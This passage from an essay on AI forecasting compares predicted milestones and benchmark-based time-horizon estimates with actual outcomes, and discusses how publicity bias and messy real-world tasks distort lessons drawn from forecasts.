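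In August, Cotra scored ten other predictions from January in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by December and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so she expected five successes in all. Models had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably produced a passable visual novel. They had also arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal, but no model was known to have organized a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She added that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

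Some of these results have received much more publicity than others. The MATH forecast, which was too low, became a standard warning, and one participant in the 2022 tournament cited it as a reason "to not underestimate future progress". The adversarial CIFAR-10 forecast from the same contest, which was too high, attracted far less attention. Accurate forecasts attract even less. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, forecasters gave a 54% chance that the winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition would score between 20% and 30%, and it did. A forecaster who learns only from the famous cases will raise every estimate, and the FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 show that estimates can be raised too much.

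A forecast can also predict test results accurately but overestimate performance on the work the test is meant to represent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with horizons on tasks from inside two AI companies. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes, which makes the estimates roughly nine and six hours. The internal tasks are messier and harder to check than METR's, so the gap is not an error in forecasting METR's results. But anyone who used those results to predict how much AI could do inside a company would have been much too optimistic, and checking forecasts only against benchmark results would not have revealed the mistake.
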